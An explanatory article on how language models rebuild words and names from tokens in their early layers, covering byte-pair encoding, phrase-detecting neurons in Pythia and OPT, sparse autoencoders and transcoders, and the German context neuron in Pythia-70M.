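# Detokenization: how language models assemble words and names from tokens in their early layers

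## Why language models have to rebuild words from tokens

Detokenization is the process by which a language model combines several tokens into one internal representation of a word, phrase or name. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Before the model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed list that the developers settle before training. Common words usually have their own token, but rarer words and many names are split into pieces that often mean nothing on their own. Models still use these words competently, so the network must combine the pieces somewhere. Most research on where this happens points to the first layers.

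In everyday software use, detokenization means turning a finished sequence of tokens back into text, as in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025). This step only joins strings together, needs no neural network, and is unrelated to the process of the same name inside a language model.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models get their token list from byte-pair encoding, the de facto standard according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026). It began in 1994 as a compression method that repeatedly replaced the most frequent pair of adjacent bytes in a file with a single unused byte. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to split words into smaller units in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time had fixed vocabularies of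 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle other words.

Their version starts with every word split into characters, plus a mark for the end of the word. The algorithm merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol, then recounts the pairs and repeats. The paper's demonstration program runs on four words with made-up counts: "low" (5), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". No other pair occurs more often, so "es" becomes a symbol. The next merges produce "est", "est" with the end mark, "lo" and "low" (seven occurrences each), "ne", "new", the whole of "newest", "low" as a complete word and, with the tenth merge, "wi". "Newest" is then a single symbol, while "widest" consists of "wi", "d" and "est" with the end mark.

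To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the same merges. "Lowest", which is not in the toy corpus, becomes "low" plus "est", which matches its grammatical structure. But "west" becomes "w" plus "est" and "nest" becomes "n" plus "est", although "est" is not a superlative ending in either word. The procedure cannot distinguish these cases because it relies only on a table of counts.

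The final vocabulary size is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges, and the number of merges is the only setting the developer chooses. Many newer tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters so they can encode any text. Much of the research uses two open models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which have vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

Merging the most frequent pair at each step compresses text well, because each merge shortens the corpus by roughly the number of times the pair occurs. But as *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) points out, a pair can be frequent either because its parts belong together or because each part is common and the two often appear side by side. Raw frequency does not distinguish these cases. It also does not reliably identify morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. Many frequent strings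 are not morphemes and many morphemes are not especially frequent, which is the central criticism in *The Morphemic Origin of Zipf's Law* (2025). Unigram tokenization produces units closer to morphology, but it is harder to implement and takes more resources, and developers seldom use it. Other methods change the merging itself by adding cues about morphemes or, in two 2025 proposals described by *LiteToken* (2026), by letting merges cross word boundaries so that a common phrase can become one token. Even a tokenizer of that kind splits rarer words into pieces.

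*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of how the standard method splits real words in Llama-2-7b. The model's tokenizer cuts "northeastern" into _n, ort, he and astern, where the underscore stands for the space before the word. Neither "north" nor "east" appears as a token, and "he" is an unrelated English pronoun. "Hawaii" becomes two tokens, _Hawai and i, while "hawaii" becomes four, _ha, w, ai and i. The two spellings share only the final "i", which doesn't identify the place by itself. To treat them as the same place, the model has to combine two different sequences of tokens into the same meaning.

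These are all canonical tokenizations, the ones the model's own tokenizer produces. Byte-pair encoding applies its merges by a fixed rule until none is left, so each text has exactly one canonical tokenization, a property that *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) builds into its formal definition. Many other sequences of tokens from the vocabulary would spell the same text. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with "sampler". If the canonical tokenization is _sam and pler, then _sa, mp, ler is also valid, and so is _s, ample, r. Seven letters can be split in 64 ways, and the number doubles with each further letter, although the vocabulary rules some of them out. Developers ordinarily train a model on canonical tokenizations alone, so its performance on non-canonical ones tests whether it has learned anything about the word beyond one particular sequence of tokens.

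### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and four parts of their design matter for detokenization. The first is the embedding table, which holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. The model begins by looking up the vector for each token in the text. The token "ort" gets the same vector in "northeastern" as in any other word.

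The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7b. At each position in the text there is a running sum, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, its hidden state, is

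$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(\ell)}$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so whatever it writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. If information about a token disappears from a hidden state, some component has removed it or written over it.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes, for the current position, a set of weights over positions in the text. It then copies a weighted mixture of what it finds there into the current position's stream. The weights depend on the vectors themselves, so a head can learn to look for a particular kind of token. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, write the operation out for GPT-2, a small open model from 2019. With one head and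 the bias left out, the amount added at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v(x_j)$$

where $v(x_j)$ is what the head copies from position $j$ and the weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ add up to one.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes an activation value from the position's current vector and adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by that value. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token.

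On the simplest picture, neither attention nor an MLP can rebuild "northeastern" alone. An MLP at the position of "astern" can't detect the "n" three positions back. An attention head can fetch the "n", but it outputs a weighted mixture of copied vectors, and a mixture of four meaningless fragments is not yet a word. The natural division of labour is for attention to gather the fragments into one place and for the MLP to respond to the combination. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a made-up circuit of this kind, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the mixture of the two by raising the score of "Prize".

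### Why the last token

The condition $j \le i$ in the attention sum means that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at "ort" is therefore the same whether the text continues with "he" and "astern" or stops there. The model can first combine all the tokens of "northeastern" at the last one, "astern". It could also do this at a later position, but experiments usually find the assembled word at the last token.

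The reason is easier to see with names. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model reading "Space Needle" cannot attach facts about Seattle to "Space" before it reaches "Needle", because the text might continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station". They add that a model can sometimes identify a name before its last token. After "The", "E" and "iff", it may already have enough information to settle on the Eiffel Tower, with two tokens still to come. How early this happens depends on the context and how frequent the name is. In such cases the model is guessing the rest of the name, and it is more likely to do this when there are fewer possible continuations.

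### The detokenization hypothesis

The use of "detokenization" for a process inside the model comes from *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models of up to 64 layers with a modified MLP that made single neurons easier to interpret, then looked for patterns in what the neurons responded to. In the early layers they found many that responded to words of several tokens. One fired on "ing" when the previous token was "Trend", so in effect it responded to the word "Trending". They proposed a rough layout in which early layers "de-tokenize", middle layers deal in more abstract ideas, and late layers "re-tokenize", turning words back into the tokens the model must output. They called all of this very preliminary. According to Kamoda and colleagues, Lad and colleagues used the term in 2024 to name a hypothesis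 about the first of four stages of processing.

In its current form, the detokenization hypothesis holds that early layers convert fragments into representations of whole words and names, which later layers then use. It claims both that a single vector comes to represent the word as a unit and that this vector is ready within the first layers. The first claim could be true without the second. It is also possible that no such vector ever forms. A model could leave the fragments where they are, and later heads could attend to all of them whenever a prediction requires it. The model's outputs might look much the same either way.

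Feucht and colleagues give a reason to expect language models to treat some words and phrases as units. Llama-2-7b receives "patrolling" as two tokens, "pat" and "rolling", and the word's meaning does not follow from them, just as the meaning of "break a leg" does not follow from "break" and "leg". No general rule for combining parts will produce these meanings, so the model must have stored something about each particular sequence. Feucht and colleagues call the set of such units that have no single token in the tokenizer the model's implicit vocabulary. The argument does not settle whether this information is stored in early layers or whether looking up a word produces a single vector, and both questions need experiments.

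### Present, used or needed

Three techniques recur in the experiments. The first is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states or neuron activations to predict some property, such as which token came just before. If the probe predicts the property accurately on text outside its training set, the property can be read from those vectors.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. If the model then does worse at a task, the task depended on that component in some way.

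Activation patching copies an internal vector from the model's run on one input into its run on another. Any resulting change in the output comes from a difference between the two inputs that the vector carries.

What an experiment shows about the "Nobel Peace" circuit depends on the technique. A probe at the position of "Peace" would detect "Nobel" there even if no neuron used it. Patching can test whether the information is used, but its results depend on the direction of the patch. When Heimersheim and Nanda copy vectors from a run on random words into the run on "Nobel Peace", they find that every part of the circuit is necessary for the completion: both embeddings, the head and the neuron. When they copy from the intact run into the run on random words, only the neuron's output is sufficient to restore "Prize". The head's output fails because it delivers "Nobel" to a position that does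 not hold "Peace". The same happens in any circuit that requires all its inputs together, as a circuit for assembling a word does almost by definition. An experimenter who only tried to restore the behaviour, one component at a time, could therefore conclude that the attention head has no part in it.

Ablation is cruder because zeroing a component disturbs everything it contributes to, including the model's information about the text's language and the kind of sentence. A drop in performance may therefore have nothing to do with the word under study. Ablation can also understate a component's role, because other heads sometimes compensate when one is removed. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the other heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

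The same distinction applies to the remaining kinds of evidence. A neuron that fires on "Trending" shows that the combination is present at that point. Decoding a hidden state with the model's own later layers goes a little further than a probe, because the model itself can perform that readout. Reading the weights without running the model shows what a first-layer head tends to attend to, regardless of what it does on a given text. Deleting whole layers is a coarse test of whether the model needs them. Feeding a model odd splits and misspellings measures how much variation it tolerates, but not how it does so. If a hidden state can replace a word's several tokens as a single input, it is enough to stand for the word.

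Papers number layers differently. Feucht and colleagues number the 32 layers of Llama-2-7b from 0 to 31 and give the embeddings the number −1, so their "layer 1" is the second layer. Other authors start at 1. Comparing layer numbers across papers therefore requires knowing how each paper counts, since numbers that differ by one may refer to the same layer.

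## Neurons that fire on particular token sequences

Elhage and colleagues found neurons in the early layers of their models that fire on the last token of a split word, as the "Trending" neuron does on "ing". Others fire at the end of famous people's names, compound words and commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Each neuron's activation depends on at least one earlier token, so attention must already have brought some information about that token to the position where the neuron fires.

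Elhage and colleagues found neurons in the late layers that do the reverse, helping the model spell a word out. One in the last layer fires on "st" and raises the probability that the next token is "rag", as in "stragglers", which the tokenizer splits into "st", "rag" and "glers". Another fires on "n" and promotes "app", the second piece of "nappies". They compare such neurons to extra entries in the output vocabulary that become available only after certain tokens. It is hard to tell whether the model has already selected the whole word when these neurons fire. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, note that a neuron might promote "el" after "E" and "iff" because the model has already selected "Eiffel Tower", or only because it has recognised the beginning of the name.

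These findings come from specially constructed models, as Feucht and colleagues note. In a standard transformer, the activation function applies to each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with one in which the neurons compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax turns a list of values into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest values getting nearly all of the total. When each neuron's value is multiplied by its share, four neurons with the values 4, 1, 4 and 1 become about 2, 0, 2 and 0, while four neurons at 1 each become a quarter. Because this shrinks a pattern spread over many neurons but preserves a pattern in one neuron, training favors neurons with a single meaning. The same team had made almost no progress in understanding early MLP neurons in standard models.

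To measure the effect, some of the authors rated neurons without knowing which model they came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, typically reading 20 snippets of text on which it fired strongly, and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The new design raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% at 64 layers. Elhage and colleagues later added a warning to the paper that a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly can have several when it fires weakly. They no longer thought that a neuron's strong activations were a good guide to its weak ones. They also suspected that their design hides some features, because it matched the performance of standard models only with an extra normalization step, which can scale small, spread-out patterns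 back up. The neurons they found are real, but a standard model might represent the same words differently.

### Searching with sparse probes

Gurnee and colleagues looked at standard models: seven from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI released, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons. They chose a feature of the text first and then looked for the neurons that best predict it. Their tool was the k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use at most $k$ neurons. With $a$ as the vector of activations of all neurons in one layer at one token position, the probe predicts that the feature is present when

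$$w^\top a + b > 0, \qquad \|w\|_0 \le k$$

where $\|w\|_0$ is the number of weights in $w$ that are not zero. With $k=1$ the probe is one neuron and a threshold. A probe that can draw on thousands of neurons may piece the feature together from scraps of information even if the model never does so, and a small $k$ leaves little room for that.

The difficulty is in choosing the neurons. A layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which makes about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. The quickest shortcut gives each neuron $j$ a score, the difference between its average activation on the positive examples $P$ and on the negative examples $N$:

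$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}$$

The probe keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest scores and fits its weights only on those. Gurnee and colleagues also tried slower methods. One starts from many neurons, then repeatedly drops those with the smallest weights and retrains. Another can find the provably best set when $k$ is small, though it often reached their one-minute time limit.

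They scored the probes on text outside the training set. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Averaged over all models and more than 100 features, using the best layer for each, a probe on one neuron chosen by mean difference reached an F1 of 0.832, compared with 0.573 for a randomly chosen neuron. With eight neurons, the scores were 0.890 and 0.755. Slower selection methods did about as well as mean difference. Even random neurons carry much information about most features, so a probe's score means little without a random-neuron baseline.

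### "Social security"

The features relevant to detokenization are 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "living room". Each word is a single token, but the model still has to combine them. Gurnee and colleagues took these phrases from the thousand most frequent word pairs in their text, after removing pairs in which one word strongly predicts the other. For each phrase they collected 2,000 short snippets ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word. The probe received the activations at the last token, so a neuron that responds to "security" after any word would fail the test.

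Many single neurons passed the probing test almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues ran the same neurons on a much wider range of text, each one fired on a large number of unrelated n-grams. For example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model fires on "factors" after "prime", but also on "Coven" after "International". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron detects a fragment of German. The probe missed the unrelated n-grams because its negative examples contained only phrases similar to the target.

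A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, so it cannot identify a phrase by itself. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that fire on "social security" and mostly stay inactive when only one of the two words is present. Each also fires on other text, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

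Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security", while any other phrase produces an activation of up to 2 in one of them and 0 in the other two. No threshold on a single neuron isolates "social security", but the three activations sum to 3 for that phrase and at most 2 for any other. The method works as long as the other phrases that activate each neuron overlap little. Gurnee and colleagues show similar combinations for all 21 phrases in layers 1 to 3 of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They count layers from 0 and exclude layer 0 because Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token.

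The individual neurons mostly do not respond to half-phrases, so the good score from several neurons together does not come from adding up separate word detectors. A probe could find "social security" that way, by adding a neuron that detects "social" in the previous position to one that detects "security", even if the model never joined the words. Gurnee and colleagues also found that single neurons predicted the phrases better than random mixtures of all the neurons in a layer, which suggests that the model organizes this information by neuron, with a few neurons to each phrase.

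### Why phrases share neurons

There are far too many phrases for each to have its own neuron. Llama-2-7b's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion possible pairs and 33 trillion possible triples, while the largest Pythia model has about half a million neurons. Most of the possible sequences never occur in real text, but an enormous number still do. GPT-3 has about five million neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues think it probably has information about more people than that, nearly all of whose names take several tokens.

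Superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, causes interference. When neuron 111 fires, later layers receive some evidence for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Gurnee and colleagues argue that n-grams are unusually easy to store this way because only one pair of tokens can end at any position. The model therefore only needs to separate a strong signal from weak ones, and doesn't need to distinguish two phrases present together from one present at double strength.

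N-grams are also easy to detect cleanly. Once attention has brought a signal for "social" to the position of "security", a single neuron can test for both words. If $x$ and $y$ are 1 when the respective word is present and 0 otherwise, a neuron that computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, has the value 1 when both words are present and 0 in every other case. By contrast, a feature such as "this text is French" has to be built up from many weak clues. Experiments since then support this division of labour between attention and MLP: across twelve models, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) finds that early attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the last position of a word, where the MLP in layer 1 combines it with the token already there.

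Gurnee and colleagues also looked for traces of superposition in the weights. Their argument starts from a small geometric construction. To store $n$ features in only two dimensions, place them at equal distances around a circle of radius $\alpha$. Each feature then has a detector that measures how far the stored vector points in that feature's direction, adds a bias $b$ and sets negative results to zero. When feature $i$ is present, the detector for feature $j$ has the value

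$$\text{ReLU}\!\left(\alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi (i-j)}{n} + b\right)$$

The right detector should have the value 1 and all others 0. The nearest neighbours on the circle are the hardest to silence, and doing so requires

$$\alpha^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

With five features, the radius, which is also the length of each detector's weight vector, is about 1.2 and the bias is −0.45. With 50 features, the radius is about 11 and the bias is −126. Fitting more features into the same space requires larger weights and a more negative bias.

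When Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the two quantities for every neuron in all seven Pythia models, the early layers stood out from the rest, with the large weights and strongly negative biases that the construction predicts. They conclude that roughly the first 25% of MLP layers use much more superposition than the later ones. The evidence is indirect. The construction describes features that share space in the residual stream but each have their own detector, whereas the "social security" neurons are themselves shared. Gurnee and colleagues expect the same pattern in both cases but acknowledge that something other than superposition could produce it.

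### Firing and use

None of this shows that later layers use the "social security" neurons. Those layers could ignore the neurons, or rely on them only for their other meanings.

Gurnee and colleagues also used probes to find neurons that track facts about people, such as occupation or gender. When they set individual neurons of this kind to zero, the model classified people by these facts almost as well as before. Either the model had worked out the fact earlier and these neurons merely responded to it, or other neurons made up for the loss. Removing neurons that mark a language or a type of document did have a measurable effect, but Gurnee and colleagues' evidence for the compound-word neurons consists of activations and weights.

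### Neurons for single tokens and trigrams in OPT

A neuron adds a direction to the residual stream, and comparing this direction with each token's output vector shows which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) did this for OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either exactly zero or positive.

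A neuron counted as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 such neurons. Most respond to variants of one word. For example, a neuron in layer 10 fires on "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling", with or without a space in front. The detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover over 10,000 because each mostly covers tokens that earlier layers don't.

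These neurons fire on their token regardless of what came before it, so they do not assemble words, but their outputs are relevant to detokenization. The "school" neuron promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", all plausible next tokens, and lowers the scores of "school" and "schools", the tokens that activate it. A neuron for "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". Over 80% of the token detectors write a direction that points away from the tokens that activate them. Voita and colleagues interpret this as a mechanism for removing information about the current token, which would be a way to clear out a fragment once the model no longer needs it. That would also fit the token erasure that Feucht and colleagues later measured with probes. But the same direction makes the model less likely to repeat "school" immediately after "school", and the output directions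 don't show whether a neuron learned it for that reason alone.

For trigrams, Voita and colleagues used the same 95% thresholds and allowed up to 50 trigrams per neuron. Larger models have more trigram detectors, and the number of trigrams they cover jumps at 30 billion parameters. Their definition may include neurons that don't combine tokens. If a token is so rare that only a few dozen trigrams in the sample end with it, a neuron that fires on that token alone will meet the criteria.

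Much of the difference between OPT's neurons dedicated to a few tokens and Pythia's heavily shared neurons comes from the methods used to find them. Voita and colleagues searched the whole network for neurons that met a strict standard, and only a minority did. Gurnee and colleagues started from particular phrases and checked what else the best neurons for those phrases responded to. Model size and design also matter. The largest OPT model is nearly ten times the size of the largest Pythia model, and OPT's ReLU activation function produces exact zeros, which Pythia's smoother function does not. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies normalization after each component instead of before it, lacks the sparse pattern found in all the other OPT models.

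### Features learned by a second network

If phrases are stored across shared neurons, researchers can train a second network to separate them. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a list of directions, called features, with only a few active at each position. The list can have many more features than the hidden state has dimensions, so a phrase can have its own feature. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, examined a widely used set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small and estimated that 35% to 45% of the features rebuild common single tokens and almost 70% rebuild common bigrams. Single tokens dominate in the early layers and bigrams in later ones, which is expected if attention needs some layers to combine information.

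Dooms and Wilhelm do not take this as evidence that the model treats these bigrams as units. An autoencoder is trained to minimize its average error, and some n-grams occur over a million times as often as others. Giving a common sequence its own feature therefore reduces the error whether or not the model treats it as a unit. To test this for single tokens, they gave the autoencoder a lookup table that supplies a base vector for the current token, so the features no longer had to reconstruct that vector. Fewer than 5% of the features then responded to any single token on its own, and the autoencoder reconstructed hidden states as accurately as before with about 25% fewer active features. They left a similar table for bigrams to future work, so it is unclear how many of the bigram features come from the statistics of the text.

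A transcoder is a similar network that learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using sparse features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested transcoder features and the MLP's own neurons on a large set of probing tasks. Overall, the neurons did as well or better in every model tested. The tasks on which transcoders did better were consistently the compound-word tasks from Gurnee and colleagues.

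Shabalin and Piotrowski then extended the comparison to 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. Neurons still reached an average AUC of 0.988. The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random example with the phrase higher than a random example without it. But the text that most strongly activated each chosen neuron contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. Neuron 111 had shown the same mismatch on "prime factors". A neuron can therefore get a nearly perfect probe score while mainly responding to something else. The test considers one neuron at a time, so it does not rule out combinations of neurons like the one for "social security".

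The neurons of Gemma 4 26B A4B, a newer open model from Google, matched more often, in 20.1% of cases. It is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many alternative MLPs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that having many more neurons leaves more of them available for specific phrases.

Transcoders are clearly better than single neurons at isolating phrases, but it is less clear that their phrase features correspond to anything in the model. In the late layers, over half of all feature activations come from features that closely match a single neuron. That share is near zero in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, one of the models examined. Features without a matching neuron vary more between training runs and follow the MLP's computation less closely. Since single neurons rarely pick out a two-word phrase in these models, the transcoders' phrase features probably belong to this less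 stable group.

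## The German neuron and other neurons that mark language or domain

"Die" is a verb in English and an article in German, so a token's meaning can depend on the kind of text around it. Some neurons indicate the kind of text throughout a passage. Gurnee and colleagues call them context neurons. A neuron for "prime factors" fires once, at the end of the phrase, while a context neuron for French is active throughout a French text.

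### Neurons for languages, code and sources

Gurnee and colleagues expected context features to have dedicated neurons, even though phrase features share neurons. Interference between context features would do more harm, because the language of a passage affects almost every prediction in it. Contexts can also overlap, as when a Python file contains comments in French, whereas only one n-gram is present at a time.

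The 27 features they probed for were nine European languages in the proceedings of the European Parliament, nine programming languages in GitHub files, and nine sources within the Pile, including Wikipedia, US patents and Enron emails. The Pile is the public corpus that EleutherAI used to train Pythia. Each label applies to a whole passage of up to 512 tokens, so they averaged each neuron's activation over the passage and trained the probes on the averages. The averages do not show whether a neuron fires on all French tokens or only on French nouns. To rule out the second possibility, they also recorded the best neurons' activations token by token.

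Researchers have found neurons that are active almost exclusively in one context, mostly in the middle layers. For example, nearly every programming language has the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter Pythia fires on it only in Go code. The embedding of "return" is the same in every language, so later layers can use this neuron to tell Go's "return" from the others.

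The neurons don't match their labels perfectly. Many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments, and the French neuron fires on French names in text that is not French. The labels have problems too. The European Parliament text is all similar in style and topic, so a probe might pick up something other than language. An automatic classifier assigned the code labels, and accuracy was lowest for HTML and XML, which contain a lot of ordinary prose. Gurnee and colleagues think each of these neurons has a single meaning but say this is extremely difficult to prove, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in any random sample of text.

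They then set individual context neurons to zero at every token and measured the model's loss. Loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a higher loss means worse predictions. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. If the loss started at 3.0, this rise would cut the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. Loss on text outside the neuron's context barely changed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

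The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so a single one could matter less. Other neurons might do the same job, or several specific neurons might replace one general one. Gurnee and colleagues describe this kind of splitting for words in capital letters. A small model may have one neuron for all of them, while a larger one can have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. So far, the strong effect of a single context neuron has been found only in a very small model.

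### One neuron for German

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of a context neuron, a German neuron in the same small model, the six-layer Pythia-70M. Two of its researchers also worked on the earlier study.

For every neuron in the model, Gurnee and colleagues collected 10,000 activation values on German text and 10,000 on English text, again from the European Parliament. They fitted a one-neuron probe to 16,000 of each neuron's values and tested it on the other 4,000. The best neuron was number 669 in layer 3 (L3N669), with an F1 of 0.97. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 3 is the fourth of six. The probe only separates German from English, so the score alone does not rule out that the neuron also responds to Dutch.

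To measure how much the model depends on L3N669, Quirke and colleagues held the neuron at its average activation on English text. This raised the fully trained model's loss on German text by over 10%. Holding the neuron at its English average removes only the signal that the text is German, whereas setting it to zero could also disturb later layers that may have adapted to a constant activation on English text.

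### Separating direct from indirect effects

A neuron can change a prediction directly, by adding to the scores of some tokens, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Quirke and colleagues separated these two effects with a form of activation patching, using a method from McGrath and colleagues.

Let $n$ be what the neuron adds to the residual stream on a German text, and $\bar n$ what it adds when held at its English average. Let $L(a, c(b))$ be the loss when the neuron's own contribution to the final vector is $a$ and the later layers produce the outputs that they would produce after receiving $b$. The three effects are

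$$\text{total} = L(\bar n, c(\bar n)) - L(n, c(n))$$

$$\text{direct} = L(\bar n, c(n)) - L(n, c(n))$$

$$\text{indirect} = L(n, c(\bar n)) - L(n, c(n))$$

Measuring the direct effect takes two runs. In the first, the model processes the text normally, and the experimenter stores the outputs of every component after the neuron. In the second, the experimenter sets the neuron to its English average and replaces the later components' outputs with the stored ones. Those outputs are then the same in both runs, so any change in loss comes from the neuron's own contribution to the final vector.

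To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter first runs the model with the neuron fixed at its average activation on English text and stores the outputs of the later components. In a second run, the experimenter leaves the neuron alone and replaces the later components' outputs with the stored ones, so the model's output changes only because of how those components responded to the fixed neuron. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, because the model converts the final vector into probabilities with a nonlinear function.

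On ordinary German text both effects were large. The direct effect is to make frequent German tokens more likely whenever the text is German. Quirke and colleagues took the 200 most frequent tokens in the German and English text and removed numbers, punctuation and tokens common in both languages, which left 188 for each language. They then compared the neuron's output direction with each token's output vector, the calculation that Voita and colleagues used on OPT. L3N669 strongly raises the scores of the common German tokens and leaves the English ones almost unchanged.

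### Trigrams that depend on the German neuron

To explain the indirect effect, Quirke and colleagues searched the German text for places where holding the neuron at its English average raised the loss most through later layers. From these they kept trigrams for which the total rise in loss was high, the model predicted the trigram well with the neuron intact, and the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. They also tested candidates outside their original sentences, placing each after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common German tokens. This random context indicates that the text is German but offers little other help in predicting the trigram.

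This left 189 trigrams. Later neurons recognize the start of each one and promote its last token, but only if L3N669 is active. Quirke and colleagues call such a sequence a contextual n-gram. Holding L3N669 at its English average more than doubled the loss on the 189 trigrams, and the increase came from the neuron's indirect effect. Individual trigrams do not correspond to individual late neurons, so the late layers probably spread each trigram over several neurons, much as Pythia's early layers do with "social security".

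Quirke and colleagues chose the trigrams because they depend on the neuron, so they are weak evidence about German n-grams in general. The paper presents them as proof that the mechanism exists and makes no claim about how many n-grams use it. The neuron may also contribute to other circuits.

The circuit also sits late in the model for a detokenization mechanism. Only two layers follow layer 3, so the neurons that complete the trigrams are in the part of the network that Elhage and colleagues associated with turning words back into tokens. Like their neuron that promotes "rag" after "st", these neurons help to continue a sequence. The German neuron makes that continuation depend on the wider text as well as the last few tokens.

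### How the circuit formed

EleutherAI published copies of each Pythia model saved during training, called checkpoints, so researchers can see when a mechanism appears. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) lists 154 of them for each model: one before training, ten after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. A step is one update of the model's weights. Quirke and colleagues give checkpoint numbers and no steps. If they number the checkpoints in order from 0, the history looks like this:

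| Checkpoint | Implied step | What happened in Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| about 10 | 512 | Loss falls sharply on English, German and nearly all the trigrams; many neurons become selective for German |
| 13 | 3,000 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.9 |
| 15 | 5,000 | Most of the other German neurons have lost their selectivity |
| 20 | 10,000 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97; until about now, ablating it has had a negligible effect on the trigrams |
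| 100 | 90,000 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

At some point in training, 229 neurons detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85. Most reached this score around checkpoint 10 and soon fell below it. Ablating them one at a time usually had no noticeable effect on either language, so the model briefly had many accurate German detectors that it hardly used. Quirke and colleagues compare this with work by Ranadive and colleagues on image classifiers, in which neurons selective for one class of image also form early and then disappear. Unlike in the image classifiers, a few of the German neurons survived and became important.

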